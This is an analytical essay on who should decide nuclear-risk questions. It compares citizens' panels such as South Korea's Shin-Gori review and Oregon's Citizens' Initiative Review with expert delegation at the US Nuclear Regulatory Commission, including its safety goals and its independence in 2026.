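Turnout affects the result crudely in Taiwan, since existing policy stands if too few people vote yes. In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) propose using turnout to choose who decides. Parliament and a randomly drawn panel of citizens vote separately on the same question. Panel members choose whether to take part, and those who do have one vote each. The constitution sets out beforehand which verdict becomes policy at each level of turnout.

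They reason that people are more willing to study an issue that affects them strongly, and that informed people are more likely to vote. High turnout is therefore a sign that the issue is important and that the citizens' verdict is reliable. Members of parliament have their own information but may be politically biased. At each level of turnout, the best rule gives the decision to the body whose mistakes are likely to harm society less.

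An invented example for a panel of 1,000 shows how this works, using the chance of a right answer instead of the cost of mistakes:

| Members who take part | Citizens right | Unbiased parliament right | Moderately biased parliament right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| 400 | 62% | 70% | 68% |
| 600 | 68% | 70% | 70% |
| 800 | 75% | 70% | 70% |

If parliament is unbiased, it should decide unless turnout is very high. A moderately biased parliament follows its bias on minor issues and the evidence on major ones, so its decisions also improve as turnout rises. In that case the citizens should decide when 200 take part, parliament when 400 or 600 do, and the citizens again when 800 do. Gersbach and Kolleck show that the best rule can switch between citizens and parliament more than once, so a single turnout threshold is not always best. If parliament is so biased that it always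 ignores the evidence, the citizens should decide at any turnout.

The model assumes that citizens share a goal and differ only in how much the issue affects them, but on nuclear power they often want different things. A party with a majority in parliament could ask its supporters on the panel to stay away, so that turnout fell and parliament decided. The model also assumes that turnout reflects interest in the issue itself. Taiwan's jump in turnout from 29.5% to 62.8% came mostly from the mayoral contests, and would have been poor evidence that voters had become better informed about reactors.

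### The Shin-Gori panel

Moon Jae-in promised to scrap two new reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, while running for president of South Korea in 2017. By the time Moon took office, builders had done almost 30% of the work and spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). The government paused construction that summer and said it would respect the verdict of a citizens' panel. A nine-member committee chaired by Kim Ji-hyung, a former Supreme Court judge, ran the process. Groups on both sides could object to nominees for the committee.

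Pollsters telephoned 20,006 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to serve. The committee drew 500 of these at random, in proportions that matched the country by sex, age and opinion of the reactors. In mid-September, 478 came to an orientation day, and 471 completed the process.

Members received a sourcebook with arguments from both sides and watched online lectures. In mid-October they spent three days together, where they heard each side's advocates, questioned specialists and discussed safety, the environment and costs in groups of about ten with a neutral moderator. The committee surveyed them along the way, and from the orientation onwards it also gave them an eight-question quiz on nuclear power:

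| Stage | Resume construction | Stop for good | Undecided | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First telephone survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | – |
| Orientation | – | – | – | 2.8 |
| Start of the final three days | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 4.8 |
| End of the final three days | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 6.0 |

In the last survey, where everyone had to pick a side, 59.5% wanted to resume construction and 40.5% wanted to stop. Both sides had gained support, and the overall figures look as if the undecided members had split almost two to one for resuming. Support for resuming rose most sharply among members in their twenties, from about 18% to 57%.

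The panel also considered the future of nuclear power in general. A majority (53.2%) wanted South Korea to reduce it, while 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7% wanted to expand it. At least one member in eight must therefore have wanted both to finish these reactors and to reduce nuclear power in the long run. These positions are consistent, because abandoning construction after spending 1.6 trillion won is different from not ordering more reactors.

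The committee recommended both, and Moon accepted. Work restarted on 25 October, according to a list of interrupted reactor projects in Greenpeace's *他山之核* (2021). The government also cancelled plans for later reactors, but Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in 2022, reversed the phase-out. The national electricity plan of February 2025 included two more large reactors.

The quiz scores are the most useful result for judging a literacy requirement. At the September orientation, the average member got 35% of the answers right and would have failed almost any exam on the subject. About a month later, in October, the average was 75%, so an exam at the start would have excluded people who were able to learn the subject. The questions covered points in the briefing material, and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from that autumn's news coverage or from practice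 at the quiz. Polls of the general public stayed close to an even split over the same months, which suggests that the process itself caused most of the change in members' opinions.

The members still disagreed after learning much more, though, and two in five still wanted to abandon the reactors. Nearly all members on both sides had rated safety as important to the decision. Some of the minority probably disagreed with the majority about how likely an accident was, and others about how much risk to accept for a steady supply of electricity.

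### Oregon's page in the voters' pamphlet

The Korean panel effectively took the place of a referendum, whereas Oregon has used smaller panels to inform voters, who then decide. Organisers of Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, invite about 10,000 voters by post and choose 20 to 24 of those who reply, so that the group resembles the state in age, sex, party, education and place of residence. The panel spends four or five days on one ballot measure and questions both campaigns and independent experts.

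The members then write a page for the state's voters' pamphlet. It lists the facts that a large majority of them consider reliable and important, followed by the best arguments for and against the measure. Taiwan's official bulletin for its 2018 referendums, 中選會's *第7案至第16案公投公報* (2018), printed each proposer's reasons and the government's response, but nothing from a group that had heard both sides.

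One of the first panels, in 2010, studied Measure 73, which imposed long minimum sentences on repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. The panel wrote a page noting that the 25-year minimum for sex crimes could apply to teenagers aged 15 to 17, and that 21 of its 24 members opposed the measure. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues showed this page to some likely voters who had not yet read their pamphlets. About 40% of them supported the measure, compared with roughly two-thirds of those who did not see the page. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote, partly because many Oregonians never read the page.

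In a 2012 experiment on a measure about corporate tax refunds, people who read the panel's page also answered more factual questions correctly than people who read other parts of the pamphlet. In experiments on 13 such panels, with more than 10,000 respondents in all, the gains were fairly even across groups of voters, though slightly smaller for some. Kristinn Már and Gastil reported in 2020 that these pages corrected readers' beliefs even on points that were awkward for their own side. The pages provide some of the benefit that supporters of an exam want without taking the vote away from anyone.

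The page may not resolve much disagreement when the evidence is mixed or values differ. In 2014 an Oregon panel studied Measure 92, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. Eleven members opposed it and nine supported it. Voters rejected it by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The margin was small enough that the page could have decided the result, but nobody can tell whether it did.

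### Who frames the question, and who turns up?

A panel can go wrong before it meets, because someone has to choose the question, the experts and the reading. In South Korea, campaigners fought over the sourcebook so bitterly that the anti-nuclear side threatened to walk out, and members did not receive it until late September. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the committee should not have asked about long-term energy policy. If organisers had asked only that broader question, the panel's main message would have been to reduce nuclear power.

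The usual safeguard is to let each side write its own case and check the other's. This doesn't guarantee fair material, because one side may have more money and better researchers. But panel members can ask the people who wrote it awkward questions and hear opponents reply, whereas someone taking a slanted exam can only give the answer the examiners want or fail.

People who decline the invitation are a harder problem. About 70% of the Koreans in the first survey were unwilling to serve, and in Oregon only a small percentage of the voters who get a letter reply. Organisers can match a panel to the population by age, education and even opinion, as the Korean committee did, but not by qualities they haven't measured, such as confidence in speaking up or willingness to change one's mind. People who accept may start with the same opinions as everyone else but react differently to the evidence.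 Payment, childcare and help with travel can bring in some people who would otherwise refuse. The remaining bias does less damage in Oregon, where everyone can ignore the panel, than in South Korea, where the government had promised to respect it.

Once a panel meets, its more educated or talkative members may sway the others. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu found in 2006 that discussion leaders strongly influenced the conclusions of public meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe. Panels with trained moderators and balanced material seem to do better. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 21 Deliberative Polls, a format developed by James Fishkin in which organisers survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, groups did not routinely become more extreme or move towards the views of their more advantaged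 members. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups tended to move towards positions that members had voiced support for, and more so when speakers had justified them well. New arguments did not have the same effect. The influence of good justification is reassuring, but people with more schooling may also find it easier to justify their opinions well.

Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* presents panels as an answer to rational ignorance and cites good evidence that participants learn. Involve promotes public participation, so it has a stake in that conclusion, but the Korean quiz scores support it. Like voters in the enfranchisement lottery, panel members know that their own opinion could matter.

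### Is following a panel just blind deference?

Cristina Lafont's objection would apply even to a perfectly fair panel. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues that when a panel decides for everyone else, other citizens have to obey people they did not choose and can't remove. The members start out typical of the public but are no longer typical once they have learned things that other citizens haven't, so most people may still oppose their verdict. Lafont doesn't think it helps to say that the others would have agreed if they had been there, since they haven't heard the reasons and can't tell whether they would have been persuaded.

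Outsiders also cannot assume that the majority on a panel shares their values. A resident of Ulsan, the industrial city near Shin-Gori, who cared most about avoiding an accident may have had more in common with the 40.5% who wanted to stop construction than with the 59.5% majority. Lafont accepts panels that challenge a policy or start a public debate, but not panels that replace public debate.

This is a strong argument against the Korean model. It is even stronger against Claudio López-Guerra's lottery, in which nobody outside the sample can vote. One reply is that people who can't study everything have to trust someone, and that a panel of ordinary citizens with no stake in the result is a better information shortcut than a party or a company. Mark Warren and John Gastil made a similar case in 2015. Voters could have used such a shortcut on California's renewable energy measure.

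Oregon's arrangement also answers much of the objection, because voters get the panel's reasons and keep the decision. The Measure 73 experiment can't show whether readers turned against the measure because of the facts about teenagers or because 21 of the 24 panel members had. Quiz results from other measures make it unlikely that readers simply copy the majority, since knowing the verdict wouldn't help them answer factual questions. Organisers could test this by giving some voters only the tally and others only the findings. If the tally caused most of the shift, they could omit it and print the reasons of both camps, so that the resident of Ulsan could see why two-fifths of a well-briefed panel still wanted to stop.

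## Who decides how safe is safe enough? Reactor safety goals and the case for expert delegation

In Taiwan, voters chose whether to use nuclear power, and engineers will judge whether the Maanshan reactor can withstand an earthquake. But someone also has to decide how small the chance of a disaster must be, and engineering alone can't answer that. In the United States, this is the job of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has up to five commissioners appointed by the president. A 1954 law requires "adequate protection" of the public. Congress never defined the phrase and left regulators to work out what it meant in practice, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

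### The 0.1% rule

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety urged the commission to state in numbers how safe a plant should be. In 1986, after years of drafts, workshops and public comment, the commission adopted two limits. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that Americans generally face. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer.

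NRC analysts usually put the existing risks at 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 people a year and 2 cancer deaths per 1,000. So:

accident limit = 0.1% × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

cancer limit = 0.1% × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in 1 million a year

If 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 100 of them die of cancer every year from other causes. The safety goal allows the plant to add up to one death every ten years, or four over a 40-year licence.

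Nobody could detect four extra deaths among 4,000, so engineers have to calculate whether a plant meets the limits. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the chances of each step in an accident. For example, a plant's core might have a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in a given year. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, and a failure kills 3% of the people within a mile, each person there faces a risk of 1.5 in 10 million a year, well below the limit.

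The answer is only as accurate as the first number. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, cites two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident, then revised that to twice as likely. If the first number in the example were too low by a factor of 13, the risk would be nearly four times the limit.

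The commissioners knew the estimates were this uncertain. In 1990 they told their staff to use the goals for judging whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, and not for licensing individual plants.

### Which steps are measurements

| Step | What the NRC chose | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk of death | National death rates | Measurement |
| Share a plant may add | 0.1% | Value judgement |
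| Whose risk counts | The average person within 1 mile or 10 miles | Some of each |
| Which harms count | Deaths, but not lost homes or farmland | Value judgement |
| Chance and effects of an accident | Engineers' models | Estimate, often very uncertain |
| Which estimate to use | The mean, not a cautious high figure | Mostly a value judgement |

Hossein Nourbakhsh, who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history of the goals, describes setting such limits as a "predominantly social and political task". The rival proposals support his view, because specialists with access to much the same data suggested different limits. Chauncey Starr, of the electricity industry's research institute, suggested an upper limit of 1 death per 10,000 people a year, because people accept about that much risk in everyday life. This was 200 times the accident limit that the NRC eventually chose. An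 industry association proposed 1 in 100,000.

The NRC's advisers also wanted to give disasters extra weight by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 100 people would then count as about 250 separate deaths. The 1986 limits have no such weighting, and they don't depend on how many people live nearby. A plant with 300,000 neighbours could cause six times as many cancer deaths as the plant in the example and still meet the goal.

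Leaving out land and homes matters even more. Radiation from the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan killed nobody quickly, but about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. That displacement would barely count under the NRC's accident limit. The advisers had mentioned farmland and aquifers in 1980, but a staff group later recommended excluding such losses, except for their economic value, because they were hard to quantify.

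Even the measured step can have odd results. By 2023 the US rate of accidental death had risen to about 6.7 per 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses, including those from fentanyl. If the NRC updated its figure, a reactor could become a third more dangerous and still meet the safety goal.

### Why leave it to experts?

Stephen Breyer wants a corps of expert officials because he thinks the existing system spends huge sums on small risks. As an appeals judge, he heard a case about a New Hampshire waste dump that was already mostly clean, where the remaining dispute was over spending $9.3 million to burn more soil. The burning would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat a little dirt there from 70 to 245, but no children ate dirt there because the site was a swamp.

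Breyer blamed a cycle in which frightened voters press Congress for strict laws, agencies then make cautious assumptions, and the alarming numbers that result frighten voters again. He wanted officials who would move between agencies and congressional staff over a career, learn how different risks compare, and have enough prestige and protection from politics to shift money from one hazard to another. If a country spends $100 million to save one person from a chemical when the same money would save 100 through vaccination, moving the money saves 99 more people. The argument is strong if the estimates are right, but the law professor Lisa Heinzerling showed in 1998 that many of the most extreme figures in this debate came from heavily discounting future lives and from replacing agencies' estimates with lower ones.

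Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, makes a psychological case for delegation. People judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, and when the picture is frightening they pay little attention to probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of a $20 fine, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 2001 attacks because fear led people to drive instead of fly.

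Sunstein proposes that officials partly insulated from politics use cost-benefit analysis to set out the likely deaths and costs before anyone acts on fear. He thinks a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. From 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and his proposal is close to how the US government already handles many risks.

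### What the public means by risk

The NRC chose 0.1% partly because it expected that people living near a plant would then have no special concern about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic had already found evidence against this prediction. In the late 1970s, he and two colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power first, while 15 professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. The professionals' rankings closely followed the number of yearly deaths from each activity or technology.

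When Slovic's team asked how many people each activity killed in an average year, the League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30, so they were rating something other than deaths when they judged its risk. Later surveys linked perceived risk to dread, which was greatest when a danger was involuntary, hard to control, potentially catastrophic, or unfair in who benefited and who might be hurt. Unfamiliar dangers also worried people more.

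Some of these concerns are values that a reasonable person could hold. Someone might accept more risk for a skier, who chooses to ski, than for a family beside a reactor, who may have had no say. Other concerns rest on facts that people can get wrong. For example, many of Slovic's respondents expected tens of thousands of nuclear deaths in a disastrous year. The group of 15 experts was too small to represent the profession, as the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later complained.

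In 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic made a larger comparison, surveying 170 toxicologists and 262 members of the public. The public tended to think of a chemical as either safe or dangerous, while toxicologists thought the danger depended on the dose. The toxicologists were right, and Portland's voters needed to avoid the public's mistake when they voted on fluoride. But toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether animal tests show what a chemical will do to people. Those in industry also saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities did, so a government that delegates a decision to toxicologists may get a different answer depending on where it recruits them.

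In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) used such findings to argue against Sunstein. If values shape which dangers people fear, as the cultural cognition thesis holds, a dispute about reactors is partly a dispute about industry, authority and equality. Cost-benefit analysis treats the whole dispute as a mistake about numbers. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006), a rejoinder to Sunstein, added that these values affect experts' judgements too.

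Sunstein replied that people who let their worldview settle a factual question are still making a factual mistake. This is convincing for a question such as how many people a meltdown would kill, but less so for how much worse it is to impose a risk than to let people choose it. Kahan, Slovic and their co-authors John Gastil and Donald Braman also conceded that delegation has one real attraction: it keeps the law out of a divisive fight over whose way of life the state should endorse.

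Their argument doesn't rule out delegation. The NRC's advisers had shown with their exponent of 1.2 that a formula can give extra weight to catastrophes. Experts could apply that kind of weight without choosing it themselves if someone asked the public how large it should be.

### How much proof should a regulator demand?

Richard Rudner's argument, which philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk, is that nobody can accept a claim without deciding how bad a mistake would be. For a regulator who suspects a crack in a reactor, the decision looks like this:

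close the plant if the chance of failure is above: cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a needless shutdown costs $20 million and a missed failure costs $10 billion, the regulator should shut the plant down once the chance of failure reaches about 0.2%. Someone who puts the cost of a failure at $20 billion, because they value an evacuated town at more than the price of its houses, should set the threshold at about 0.1%. If engineers put the chance at 0.15%, the two will disagree about whether the plant is safe enough to run, even though they accept the same estimate.

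The NRC faced a choice like this in 2001 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Its staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and they settled on mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the lid's steel, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, partly to protect the owner's finances. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the staff's main error was requiring too much evidence, which more knowledge of metallurgy would not have corrected.

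In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas disputed Richard Jeffrey's suggestion that scientists just report probabilities, arguing that values are involved before there is any probability to report. Her example was a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin. Three sets of pathologists examined the same liver slides over twelve years and counted different numbers of cancers. Classifying a borderline slide risks either needless regulation, if it is wrongly called cancer, or poisoning people, if it is wrongly called harmless. In her view, values can affect how much evidence scientists demand but can't count as evidence.

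Gregor Betz, another philosopher, defends a position closer to Jeffrey's. Scientists can hedge until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range instead of a single figure. The pathologists could have reported how many slides were borderline. This would remove much hidden judgement from risk assessments. But a reactor assessment contains thousands of such judgements, and no commissioner could review them all.

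### Voters for the ends, experts for the means

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a form of values-only voting, in which citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while legislators and experts find the means. This offers an answer to Plato's ship analogy, because passengers can choose the port without knowing how to navigate. It would also make a scientific literacy test for voters largely pointless, since someone who has never heard of a containment building can still have a considered opinion on whether a plant should be allowed to add 0.1% or 0.01% to its neighbours' risk.

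But a sensible choice of safety goal depends on its cost. Most people would prefer 0.01% if it cost nothing, but not if it doubled their electricity bills, and only engineers and economists can estimate the cost. Voters would need to see several levels of safety with a cost for each, much as Anne Jeffrey wants expert bodies to offer several acceptable options.

The means also contain value judgements that look technical. When the NRC considers a safety improvement, it puts a price on each person-rem of radiation avoided (one rem of dose to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people). Imagine an improvement that costs $20 million and avoids 5,000 person-rem:

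| Price per person-rem | Source of the price | Value of the improvement | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Industry proposal, 1981 | $0.5 million | No |
| $1,000 | NRC, 1983 | $5 million | No |
| $5,200 | NRC, 2022 | $26 million | Yes |

Inflation and new estimates of cancer risk explain part of the increase. The rest depends on how much a life is worth, a question Christiano would leave to citizens.

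After Fukushima, NRC staff recommended in 2012 that 31 US reactors have filters on their emergency vents to trap radioactive material during an accident. The benefits they could estimate in dollars did not justify the cost, but they thought the uncertainties did. The commissioners ordered stronger vents without filters, and in 2015 they decided not to pursue a filter requirement. Sweden, Germany, France and Switzerland had installed such filters years earlier. American engineers knew how the filters worked, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain why the US chose differently.

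The division of labour can still be useful. Voters or legislators could set the 0.1%, the price of a person-rem and the list of harms that count, which would settle a large part of what the NRC decided in 1986. Experts would still make many smaller value judgements, so citizens would still need some way to tell whether the experts deserve trust.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2011 that anyone with a secondary education and access to the internet can judge which experts to trust. Like Alvin Goldman, she would have citizens check experts' credentials, conflicts of interest and agreement with one another. She would also have them ask whether an expert has a history of misleading people, submits work to other experts, and answers objections instead of repeating refuted claims. Anderson applied these tests to climate change and found the answer easy to reach. She thought many Americans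 reject the scientific consensus because of partisan media and because they rarely talk to people who disagree, not because judging the experts is too hard.

Reactor safety is a harder case because the engineers with the best credentials often also have a conflict of interest. The tests also work less well when specialists disagree, as some do about whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer.

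### How accurate are experts?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 28,000 forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields who had read up on the subject, and less accurate than simple formulas that projected recent trends. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory. But the experts and the well-read outsiders did far better than a group of undergraduates. Bryan Caplan pointed out that Tetlock had also left out easy questions, on which experts would have had a larger advantage over the public.

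Newer work has mostly supported Tetlock's doubts about social forecasting. In 2023 Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the results of tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction in the United States. On average the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams with expertise in the subject did somewhat better.

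In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, compared specialists' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. By 2025 enough of the questions had answers for a first assessment, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were badly surprised when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%.

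Estimating a failure rate takes a different skill from predicting an election, and engineers have better data, but they are still often too sure of themselves. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke reviewed studies in which 320 specialists, in fields from volcanoes to public health, gave ranges for quantities whose true values the researchers knew or would soon learn. About seven in ten did so badly that their stated confidence was not credible by the usual statistical standard. Giving more weight to those who did well on such questions produced better combined estimates. This is the weighted voting described in the jury-theorem literature, and it is practical here because ten engineers can take a test that would be much harder to design for ten million voters.

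Reactors' accident record is too short to settle much. The NRC has long used a benchmark of one core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect two melts. There have been five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. At the benchmark rate, five or more would happen only about 5% of the time. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If they count as a single event, the total is three, and three or more would happen about a third of the time. Chernobyl also had a design that the NRC would never have licensed. Experts' estimates could be several times too low without this record proving it, which is a reason to want regulators who have nothing to gain from believing those estimates.

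### The regulator's independence in 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and approve reactors faster. The next month he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Federal law allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The Supreme Court has since made such dismissals much harder to challenge. On 29 June 2026, it ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president can remove the heads of multimember agencies without cause (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy*). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence. Chief Justice John Roberts defended the ruling on democratic grounds, arguing that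 officials answer to the president, who answers to the people. Sotomayor thought Congress had good reason to keep subjects such as nuclear energy at a distance from party politics.

Earlier that month, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had defended the agency's autonomy by saying that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). He also argued that regulators had to license reactors faster because demand for electricity was rising quickly.

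The clearest test so far is a radiation rule about 50 years old. It requires plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal maximum. A plant whose workers receive 2 rem a year, against a limit of 5, must still reduce the dose where it reasonably can. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace this principle with a requirement for stricter measures as doses approach the limit, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026). Nieh told reporters that the change would remove ambiguity and that the dose limits would stay the same.

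Two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, were not reassured. In a letter to Nieh that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, they pointed out that the proposal would let plants average workers' doses over several years and, in some circumstances, apply for higher dose limits for the public. They also asked for every formal dissent by NRC staff and every letter from the agency's safety advisers on the rewrite of 47 regulations. By then the NRC had proposed nearly all the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

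Trump's order called for "science-based radiation limits". Science is relevant to part of this, since the old principle makes most sense if even small doses carry some risk. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon that assumption. But the word "reasonably" in that principle is about how much money to spend on avoiding a small chance of cancer, and biology can't determine that. An elected president has a better claim to decide it than an engineer does, but the claim is weaker when the president presents the decision as a scientific correction, because voters then can't see that anyone has made a choice on their behalf.

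Roberts's chain of accountability also gives voters little control over a subject like this. Someone who wants stricter radiation rules can vote against the president's party, but that vote also has to express their views on taxes, wars and abortion. Congress could make the choice more visible by writing the acceptable risk and the price of a person-rem into law. It would then need officials who could tell a president that a favoured reactor had failed the test, and since June it has been much harder for Congress to protect their jobs.
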